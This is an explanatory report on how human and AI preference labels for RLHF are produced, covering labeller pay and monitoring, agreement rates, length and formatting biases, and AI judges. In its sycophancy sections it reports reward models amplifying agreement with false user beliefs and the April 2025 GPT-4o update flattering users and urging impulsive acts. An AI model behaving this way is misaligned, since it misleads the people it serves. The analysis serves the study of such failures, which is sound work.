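The sociologist Antonio Casilli found that data labellers are mostly 18 to 30 years old, earn little for their level of education and live in low-wage countries (AFP, 2025). Labelling began as general work, but as models improve, judging their answers in mathematics, chemistry or a less common language takes more specialised knowledge. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed more than 500 annotators, about a third of its team, and its messages suggested that it wanted specialists instead.

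Dzieza also attributes the change to the limits of models trained on people's ratings, which had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was the exception because code could be checked automatically. Developers wanted similar checks for work such as financial analysis and advertising, so they began paying professionals to write rubrics.

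An expert on such a project might first have to find a request the current model can't handle, called a "stumper" in the trade. The expert then writes the rubric and an ideal answer, or "golden output", and sometimes a step-by-step account of how to reach it. Other workers grade the rubric or use it to score responses, although AI judges now do much of the scoring in training. Mercor also has teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers role-play a real workplace. One team invented a mining company that was considering a move into data centres. These teams produce a hundred or more emails, forecasts and meeting notes, which a second team uses to write tasks that a model fails, along with new rubrics and golden outputs.

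The change makes each expert's judgment matter more. If a lawyer leaves an important point out of a rubric, thousands of responses may be scored without it during training, whereas a labeller who picks the wrong answer in a comparison gets only one record wrong.

Some contractors still rate chatbot output directly. A contractor whom Dzieza calls Katya began at Mercor by writing rubrics, but her second project was to rate conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. In CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*, Alex Ratner, chief executive of the data company Snorkel AI, predicts that all useful training data will have some human input for the foreseeable future, and that all of it will also need automated methods. He has a commercial reason to predict this, because Snorkel sells that combination. Its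 experts design the tasks and rubrics, and AI does much of the quality checking.

### What labellers earn and what developers pay

The highest pay rate is more than 200 times the lowest. The top rates come from a Bloomberg article summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. The lowest come from AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an investigation based on more than 50 interviews with workers for Outlier and its competitors. The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike* attributes the Irish figure to a union organiser.

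| Work | Country | Pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up chief executives and venture capital partners, Surge AI | Not given | Up to $1,000 an hour | Bloomberg, via Slashdot |
| Medical secretaries, film directors, private detectives and others, Mercor | Not given | $20 to $185 an hour | Mercor's job adverts, via Slashdot |
| Copywriting, Mercor | Not given | From $45 an hour | Recruiter's advert |
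| Training Google's model, Appen | US | $14.50 an hour from 2023 | Silva |
| Prompting models and judging their responses, Outlier | UK | $15 an hour to start | One worker |
| Outlier work, counting unpaid time | Germany | $7 an hour | One worker's estimate |
| Outlier work, counting unpaid time | US | Under $5 an hour | One worker's estimate |
| Outlier work, counting unpaid time | Portugal | About $4 an hour | One worker's estimate |
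| AI work at outsourcing firms | Ireland | About €32,000 a year | Union organiser |

Workers can earn well below the advertised rate once unpaid time is counted. The British worker in the table, a literature student called John, did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in three months. At $15 an hour for the paid work, that comes to $11.25 for each hour he put in, below the UK minimum wage. Scale says that contributors know the rate before they accept a task, and that rates depend on skills, the project and location. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) reports that Mercor contractors, at the other end of the market, described their pay as excellent.

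Better pay plausibly improves the labels, because it should attract people who know more and gives them a reason to protect their place on a project. But highly paid experts mostly do different work from $15 generalists, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of pay.

Developers and vendors seldom publish contract prices, but Mercor's contractors reportedly receive 60% to 70% of what its clients pay. At that rate, an hour for which a labeller earns $45 would cost the developer roughly $64 to $75. Mercor's own figures roughly fit this range. It says it pays out $4 million a day, which comes to $1.46 billion a year, or 73% of $2 billion.

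The cost of a dataset depends mainly on time and expertise. Suppose that judging a pair takes 10 minutes, that labellers earn $20 an hour, and that three people judge each pair. Each pair would cost the developer $14 to $17, including the vendor's share, and 40,000 pairs, about as many as in HelpSteer3-Preference, would cost between $570,000 and $670,000. With specialists on $150 an hour, the same number would cost $4.3 million to $5 million. The 10 minutes is an assumption, and other vendors may keep a different share.

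### Interviews, borrowed accounts and secrecy

Applicants to Mercor and similar platforms begin with a video interview run by an AI system. Katya's questions came from "Melvin", a male voice with no face, and were specific to her CV. According to Bianet, a Turkish news site, such systems also analyse a candidate's pace, pronunciation and filler words. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, and experienced people on Reddit complain that they see no pattern in who gets in. An interview that rewards fluency could favour confident speakers over careful judges, but the acceptance rate and the complaints of rejected applicants are not enough to establish whether it does.

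Screening is also worth little if someone other than the screened worker does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European Outlier accounts. A buyer may lack the original owner's language skills or training, and the developer would be paying for judgments the screened worker never made. The investigation is good evidence that the trade exists, but how many labels come from such accounts is unknown. Outlier requires identity documents and a video of the worker's face, and sometimes repeats the check.

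Labellers must keep the details of their work secret. Projects have code names, and managers call the developer only "the client". Mercor's contractors may say that they use their knowledge of a field to help a leading AI lab improve its models, but not what they do. Some are so afraid of breaking the rules that they replace even the code names on public forums, calling a project named Raven "Poe". Outlier's *Community Guidelines* forbid contributors to share task instructions even with other contributors.

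Secrecy probably has mixed effects on the labels. Labellers who don't know what a product is for have to guess what its users want, and those who can't discuss a hard case may settle it differently from one another. Bianet's main witness, a communications specialist it calls Victoria, said that team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines. But keeping labellers apart also makes their judgments more independent, so agreement between them is more meaningful. The evidence here, company rules and workers' accounts, doesn't show which effect is larger.

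### Timers, monitoring and cancelled projects

Most public information about the working day comes from interviews. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 people and AlgorithmWatch to more than 50. People with grievances are more likely to talk to a journalist, so these accounts show that something happens, but not how often.

Almost all the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed said that as a project went on, its requirements grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. For one retail specialist, the limit per task fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. On some Outlier projects, workers who exceed the time limit can continue at a lower rate, but they receive nothing if they haven't finished by a second limit. One worker in North Carolina said the system then scrapped the entire task.

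Discarding unfinished tasks could bias a dataset even if the remaining labels were all made carefully. The slowest tasks are probably the difficult ones, such as those with long responses or claims that take time to check, so these would be discarded most often. Labellers who want to finish in time also have a reason to judge by length, layout and tone, which are quick to assess.

Bonuses add to the pressure. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for the Paris research collective DiPLab, learned from workers that the platform had offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked all 24 hours would have 7 minutes 12 seconds per task, and someone who worked 16 hours would have less than 5 minutes. That may be reasonable for very short tasks, but not for comparing two long answers and checking their facts.

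Mercor has contractors install Insightful, a program that records their working time by tracking what they do on their computers to the second. If they haven't typed for a few minutes, they have to confirm that they are still working, and Mercor may deduct time that the program classifies as unproductive. Companies told Dzieza that they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from cheating by using AI.

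On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four EU countries over Outlier's monitoring of its workers, alleging that up to 19 trackers follow them and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it uses standard tools to prevent fraud and pay people correctly, and that workers on certain projects choose to switch on a separate tool that records their screens. Outlier's terms from August 2026 allow a screenshot about once a minute on those projects, according to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026).

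Close monitoring can make the records less accurate. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris saw colleagues disappear from a project after they admitted that a task had taken too long. He began turning Insightful off while he read the instructions, and kept working unpaid whenever he passed the time limit. If many people do this, the logs will understate how long tasks take, and a manager who trusts them may set the next limit too low. Insightful also didn't prevent the retail specialist from turning it off and asking Copilot and ChatGPT for help.

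Work can also stop without notice. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but after her project's workforce tripled, she got 3 hours in her last two weeks. Some of this follows from buying comparisons in short rounds. But every restart brings in people who have to learn the guidelines from scratch, and a vendor that keeps replacing people would also lose the gains from practice that Bai and colleagues suspected at Anthropic. Scarce work also encourages people to rush. Katya remembered everyone dropping what they were doing and rushing to take new tasks until none were left.

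### Disputes over dismissals and unpaid work

In 2025 more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's Gemini and its AI search summaries lost their jobs, most of them at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned outsourcing firm. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, which relays an investigation by Wired, reports that some were "super raters", a role that required a master's degree or a doctorate. Managers told some workers that the project was ramping down. Workers who had tried to form a union alleged retaliation, and two filed complaints with the US National Labor Relations Board. Google replied that GlobalLogic was responsible for its employees' working conditions. Some workers feared that they were training their replacement, because Google was reportedly developing a model to rate responses. Google lost experienced raters, but there is no public comparison of its ratings before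 and after the dismissals.

The labellers at Covalen in Dublin were employees, so they could strike. The firm provides Meta with content moderation and AI training, which includes teaching models how to respond to disturbing or illegal requests. The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026) reports that it announced 420 job losses in November 2025. Staff went on strike on 6, 15 and 16 January 2026. The Communications Workers' Union's *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union recognition* (2026) lists recognition, working conditions and collective bargaining as the issues. The union also objected that Covalen was offering only the legal minimum redundancy pay, which is two weeks' pay per year of service plus one week, with weekly pay capped at €600. In RTÉ's *Workers at outsourcing firm Covalen to take strike action*,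 the company said that it had always preferred to deal with employees directly and had redeployed 108 of them.

In April Covalen put another 720 jobs at risk. Eurofound (2026), the EU agency for living and working conditions, links these cuts to Meta's plan to rely less on outside suppliers for moderation. Union members voted to strike again, and Covalen said it respected their right to strike. An elected workers' committee calculated that about 400 of the 720 would get no statutory redundancy pay because they had worked there for less than two years. If that is right, more than half of the group were fairly new to the job, and some of them were judging dangerous requests, where mistakes are serious.

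Disputes about unpaid work have mostly gone to court. Steve McKinney, a former Outlier contractor, sued Scale in California in December 2024, claiming that it had promised $25 an hour but paid only part of that, and that it misclassified its workers as independent contractors. According to Bianet, Scale agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassification, unpaid waiting time and psychological harm. The settlement leaves those claims untested in court. Scale had earlier rejected the allegation of psychological harm, telling Inc. (*Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*) that safety training has to involve some sensitive material. It also told SOMO that workers on its older platform, Remotasks, choose when to work and earn at least the local minimum wage. Combs's *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance,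 report says* describes a similar class action against Surge AI, which includes a claim that the company required unpaid training.

A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch of spending about three days comparing pairs of AI answers for Outlier and earning $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended the worker's account for a breach of policy and paid nothing. AlgorithmWatch says the company did not answer its specific questions about wage theft.

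Of these conditions, unpaid training is the most directly connected to the quality of a comparison. Detailed guidelines like NVIDIA's are useful only if labellers study them, and a platform that pays little or nothing for that time gives people a financial reason to skim. Chris read his instructions anyway, at his own expense. It is unknown how many others do the same, and a developer can't tell from the finished label whether the labeller read the instructions.

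## How reliable is a human comparison?

When two people compare the same two responses, they typically agree on the better one 60% to 80% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other in about 73% of comparisons, and a separate group who supplied no training data agreed in about 77%. Researchers don't obviously agree more often. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, in which researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. At Anthropic, which did not filter its labellers by their choices, labellers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor.

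### Measuring agreement

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call two of them equal. Two people gave the same answer in only 44% of cases, but they chose opposite sides in 10%. In the rest, one person saw a tie and the other didn't. *TaP* (2025) also allowed ties and still found agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs. Its pairs came from two different models, so the differences may have been easier to see.

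Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If two labellers agree 70% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. Weighted kappa counts a large disagreement, such as "A is much better" against "B is much better", more heavily than a small one.

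Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two public datasets that had previously released only combined labels. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref, which had four labellers on each pair, and 0.39 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which had three to five. For the later HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report 0.89. Better recruitment and training may explain part of this improvement, but NVIDIA calculated the figure after removing outlying judgments and the most contested pairs. If five labellers answer +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3, only the first three judgments are kept, so a 3–2 split is counted as near-unanimity. The 0.89 therefore measures agreement in the cleaned dataset and is weak evidence of how often two of its labellers would agree on a new pair.

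### Error, unclear tasks and taste

A low agreement rate could mean that labellers are careless, that the request was unclear, or that people want different things. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by reading pairs on which labellers preferred different responses, leaving out pairs where every preference was slight. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers recorded the likely causes for 50 pairs from each dataset. The main causes appear below, and a pair can have several.

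| Likely cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Is a gold or silver necklace the better gift? One answer has 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | Two descriptions of regional hot pots, one as a numbered list and one under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one model describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
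| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | An incorrect answer about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes. That is plausible for the necklace example. But they inferred other people's reasons afterwards, from small samples, and agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (kappa of about 0.6). Some of the disagreement they attribute to taste may also be error. If a labeller picks the longer answer because it looks thorough, without noticing that it repeats itself, the disagreement would be classed as a preference about length.

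The cause of a disagreement matters because reward models tend to score one response clearly higher even when labellers are split. One of the models Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 gave the two responses scores that differed by 1.57 points on average when labellers agreed and by 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. The gap was 0.86 points when most labellers saw a tie. An assistant trained on such scores learns to satisfy one side of the disagreement. To address this, the researchers trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, which made the models better at identifying contested pairs.

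### What more labels can fix

The usual way to reduce error is to collect several labels for each pair and take the majority. Suppose one response really is better, and each labeller independently picks it 70% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three labellers are right ($0.7^3 = 0.343$) or exactly two are ($3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$), for a total of 78%. A majority of five is right 84% of the time. The gains shrink as the cost rises, and the money for three labels on one pair could instead buy one label on each of three pairs.

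Independence is the weak point. Suppose that on a fifth of pairs the worse response is fluent and contains a mistake that few people check, so each labeller is right only 30% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time on the other pairs, average accuracy is still 70%, but majorities help much less:

| Labels per pair | Majority right, if every pair is equally hard | Majority right, if a fifth of pairs are misleading |
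|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

Extra labels reduce accuracy on the misleading pairs, where a majority vote of five labels is right only 16% of the time. Labellers who secretly consult the same AI tool would also share its mistakes.

If the disagreement is about taste, there is no right answer for a majority to find. When 60% of people prefer the shorter reply, the majority of a five-person panel will choose it 68% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel almost always will. A larger panel makes the label more stable, but the label doesn't show that the other 40% of people disagree.

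### Does every answer express a preference?

Majority voting assumes that each labeller has a preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often false. It draws on Philip Converse's 1964 research, which found that people asked the same political question on separate occasions often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Psychologists later found that people also build preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.

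The paper sorts labellers' answers into four kinds, of which only genuine preferences are a sound basis for training. Developers should discard or give less weight to "non-attitudes", where the person has no preference. A "constructed" preference depends on what the person happened to notice, so developers should ask better questions and use the answers cautiously. A "measurement artifact", such as a high score for a reply the person evidently didn't read, means that the task or the screening needs fixing.

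Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling them apart by asking the same question again later, rewording it, swapping the order of the responses, and checking whether a person's answers to related questions are consistent. None of these tests would reveal that one person always takes "helpful" to mean comforting while another takes it to mean informative.

The researchers applied the first two tests to existing data from PRISM, in which people scored models' responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The same person scored near-identical items at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). One PRISM participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. One PluriHarms participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's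 safety controls, and 0 to another wording of much the same request.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled view. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the result doesn't mean that 57% of all labellers' answers are empty. Some of the inconsistencies also have an innocent explanation, because PRISM participants scored several models' opening replies side by side, and a plain greeting could reasonably lose points next to a warmer one.

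In the paper, removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm judgment for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure consistency, the researchers grouped prompts by type of harm and compared how much each person's scores varied within a group with how much random selections of that person's scores varied. They then split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew five people, and took the majority verdict on whether a prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

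The result is weaker evidence for non-attitudes than it first appears. Prompts about the same type of harm can differ greatly in severity, so a careful rater who distinguishes between them may look inconsistent, while one who scores them all 90 looks reliable. The more consistent half also gave scores 13 points higher on average, and replacing a mixed panel with a stricter one would flip borderline verdicts even if every rater had a firm opinion. The size of the effect is also uncertain. If the percentage refers to all 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 18.6% is 28 prompts, which is the sum of the two counts, but only 17 of those come from removing inconsistent raters.

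It is also unclear how far the result applies to comparisons, because a lenient person who scores everything 13 points lower than a strict one can still rank two responses in the same order. So the experiment shows that harm ratings depend on who is on the panel, but not that the excluded people had no real view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

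*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives more direct evidence about comparisons, from a small study. People compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one of which drew on their personal details. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, or 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a very small sample, and some of the changes were switches to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Still, these people were judging answers to their own questions, where a settled preference should be most likely. If people repeat their own choices only about two-thirds of the time, two different labellers are unlikely to agree much more often on similar pairs.

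People can also contradict themselves across comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that qualified evaluators often did so on complex, high-quality responses, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so a Bradley-Terry reward model has to treat at least one of the preferences as an error.

### Length and formatting

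Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but biases that labellers share do not. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for such biases in seven public datasets. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired responses, then tested which differences predicted people's choices when response length was held constant. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In another dataset, Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 points.

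People may like lists for good reasons, since they are easy to scan, but a reward model can learn that lists are good in themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection widely used to train reward models. When only one response was structured as a list, it won 65.5% of the time. The paper describes these as human choices, but Wang and colleagues point out that Skywork combines datasets labelled by people with others labelled by AI models, so the figure can't be attributed to people alone.

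Training can amplify even a modest bias. Suppose a reward model learns only the 65.5% figure from these comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this makes a list worth $\ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64$ points. RLHF ideally multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. If $\beta$ is 1, the odds of a list rise by a factor of 1.9, so an assistant that used lists half the time before training would use them 65.5% of the time afterward, matching the labels. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise about 600-fold and nearly every answer becomes a list. Real reward models weigh many features, but the example shows how training can produce a much stronger bias than the one in the human choices.

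Reward models can also exaggerate a bias before this stage. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, trying to leave everything else unchanged. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so people evidently liked lists too. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time. Across the five features, people leaned slightly against the exaggerated version, while the reward models clearly favoured it.

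Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected this by adding artificial comparisons in which the exaggerated version always lost. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, without lowering overall scores on a standard test of reward models. Developers can also act earlier, as Meta does when it drops pairs that differ too much in length.

Movva and colleagues tried changing the labels. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, and voters often preferred unsafe answers to appropriate refusals. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons that showed this pattern most strongly, a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with little effect on its other abilities. The voters may have meant what they chose, so the researchers were overruling them, not necessarily correcting mistakes. That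 is defensible for safety, but a dataset's documentation should report such decisions, because the reversed labels no longer record what the voters chose.

### Agreement with the user

Labellers can also favour responses that match the user's views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research that found this tendency in existing preference data. The resulting behaviour, in which a model endorses what the user believes even when it is false, is called sycophancy.

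Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it a fraction $p$ of the time. When the drift penalty is strong, the change in that fraction is approximately

$$\Delta p \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\, p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

where the last two terms are the average scores of responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user. If the model agrees 30% of the time, agreement scores 0.2 points higher on average and $\beta$ is 1, agreement rises by about 4 percentage points. A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs has little to amplify, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero.

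When the penalty is weak, training concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, so a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. In the experiments, reward models often gave higher scores to agreement, and this shifted behaviour in every configuration that Shapira and colleagues tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising during training. To use this method, a developer would need a way to recognise when a response endorses a false belief, which is difficult on disputed questions.

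Evidence that people like flattery is less consistent. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering version only about half the time. However, they were judging replies to opinions that the researchers had generated rather than to their own. People may react differently to praise for their own ideas, so it matters whether the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses.

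### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case of users' approval making a model worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

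Expert testers had warned OpenAI that the model felt "slightly" off. But the company's standard tests looked good, none of its release tests measured sycophancy, and the users in a small trial liked the model. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial had much the same weakness as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added as a reward. If people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, they will do so in both training and testing, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

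The case is weaker evidence about paid labellers. OpenAI believes its main reward signal, which the update weakened, had been limiting sycophancy, and it didn't report an experiment that removed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone. Afterwards, it added pre-release tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if users liked the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that one default personality couldn't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

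### Whose preferences?

A few dozen labellers can shape an assistant that hundreds of millions of people use. OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT labellers, and 19 replied. About three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. NVIDIA's labellers for HelpSteer3-Preference came from 77 countries and regions, but that doesn't make them representative, because they are still people who take this kind of work and pass the vendor's screening.

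PRISM was designed to study such differences, so it recorded participants' backgrounds and included samples that matched the census in Britain and the United States. It also asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the answers and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while fewer than a quarter mentioned any other single value. People meant different things by truthfulness, with some wanting sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. They disagreed outright about safety restrictions and about how human a model should seem.

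These answers show what came to mind first, not everything people care about, and two human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify them (kappa of 0.49). All the participants were English-speaking online workers. But the answers do show that many people wanted one behaviour by default and another on request, which a choice between two responses can't express.

Recruiting a more varied group helps only if the responses vary too. If both responses recommend the same hotel, choosing between them doesn't show how much people would pay for one. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses, which came from 21 models, differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment used one model and told it to write four responses reflecting diverse values. Those responses differed more in substance, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

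People within any group still differ. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, against a strong majority preference for lists. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices would favor lists even for those people. Adjusting for each person's taste in formatting improved predictions slightly, and it is less risky than adjusting an assistant's politics to match its user's.

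### Checking the labels

Developers and researchers mostly rely on four kinds of check: test items with known answers, repeated labels, calibration rounds and written reasons.

Test items are the simplest check on reliability. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, without being told that some pairs were identical. They gave the identical pairs the maximum score in 31 of 32 judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs and other abnormal behaviour. Test items catch people who aren't reading, but someone can pass all of them and still be a poor judge of a close pair. A developer that uses disputed pairs as tests may also remove people for having an unusual opinion.

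A developer can give several people the same pair, and can also show the same person a pair again later to check whether their choices are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to detect only very erratic labellers. Someone choosing between two options at random would still match their earlier answers at least 14 times out of 20 in about 6% of cases. The method also requires people to stay on a project long enough to do the repeats. NVIDIA's labellers made only 20 to 30 judgments each on average, so most could not have repeated that many. A vendor also cannot easily predict who will be erratic. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, demographic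 and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency.

Calibration happens before a project or early in it. For the first HelpSteer dataset, NVIDIA gave labellers a training course and preliminary assignments, and admitted only those who passed. The early weeks of the contracts Lambert describes have a similar purpose. Calibration can make an unclear task clear, but it also teaches labellers to share the buyer's tastes. Both effects raise agreement, so the developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone which one occurred.

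Written reasons help to distinguish them. Some of Community Alignment's annotators explained their choices, and Movva and colleagues used an AI model to compare 5,000 explanations with the features their own method had found in each pair. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of those features, compared with 33% when the features were chosen at random. So the explanations contain information, although many are too brief or vague to help, and people often don't know why they prefer something. Specific explanations are the most useful. If a labeller writes that a response won because it gave the correct date, a reviewer can look up the date.

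## How does an AI model produce preference labels?

To get an AI label, a developer gives a language model a single text containing instructions, a prompt and two responses, then records which response the model picks. A human labeller does much the same job, but the model also supplies a probability for each choice. The developer can train on these probabilities, so that a 0.55 probability for response A is treated differently from a 0.95 probability.

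### One label step by step

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used Google's PaLM 2 models to judge pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot replies. Each prompt began with instructions. The short version was roughly "which response is better?", and the long version resembled the guidance given to human labellers. The instructions were sometimes followed by worked examples, and then by the material to judge, such as a Reddit post and two summaries of it. The prompt ended with "Preferred Response=" so that the model would be likely to continue with "1" or "2".

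A developer can calculate the preference from the judge model's probabilities without having it write an answer. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the developer can read the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to add up to 1. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.15, and spreads the rest over other words, the first response gets 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

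To use written reasoning, the developer first asks the judge to explain which summary is better, then adds the explanation to the text and reads the two probabilities as before. In most of the tests by Lee and colleagues, this slightly increased agreement with human labels. Worked examples helped less reliably. For summaries, adding eight of them to the long instructions cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%, perhaps because the judge could already do the task and the examples interfered.

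### Correcting for order

An AI model's preference label can depend on which response comes first. When Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary and the smallest the second, so no single adjustment would suit every model.

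The usual remedy is to run the judge twice and average. Suppose a judge favours A with probability 0.80 when A comes first and 0.60 when A comes second. The averaged label is

$$\frac{0.80 + 0.60}{2} = 0.70$$

The judge prefers A in both orders, and the order only changes how strongly. If the two figures were 0.80 and 0.30, the judge would be choosing whichever response came first, and the average of 0.55 would be close to a tie.

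Averaging over both orders doubles the number of judge runs and removes only the judge's bias towards a response's position. A judge that favours longer responses will favour them in both orders, so that bias stays in the label.

### A probability or a hard choice

The developer can now round 0.70 up to a plain choice of A, called a hard label, or keep the probability as a soft label. If $q$ is the judge's probability for A, the reward model's loss is

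$$-q \ln \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q) \ln \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

With $q = 1$, this is the same loss as for a human choice of A. In the earlier example, the reward model gave A a 69% chance of winning, and a human choice of A pushed the scores apart with a strength of 0.31. A soft label of 0.70 pushes with a strength of only 0.01, because it is so close to the reward model's 69%, and it stops pushing once the score gap has grown from 0.8 to $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$.

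Soft labels are useful only if the judge's probabilities roughly match how often people prefer a response. A judge that gives 0.95 to responses that people prefer 60% of the time will make the reward model overconfident.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to train a harmless assistant without any human labels about harm. In Anthropic's earlier data, labellers had rewarded evasive answers to sensitive questions, and training a less evasive assistant would normally have meant collecting new labels. The researchers instead wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had models apply them in two stages.

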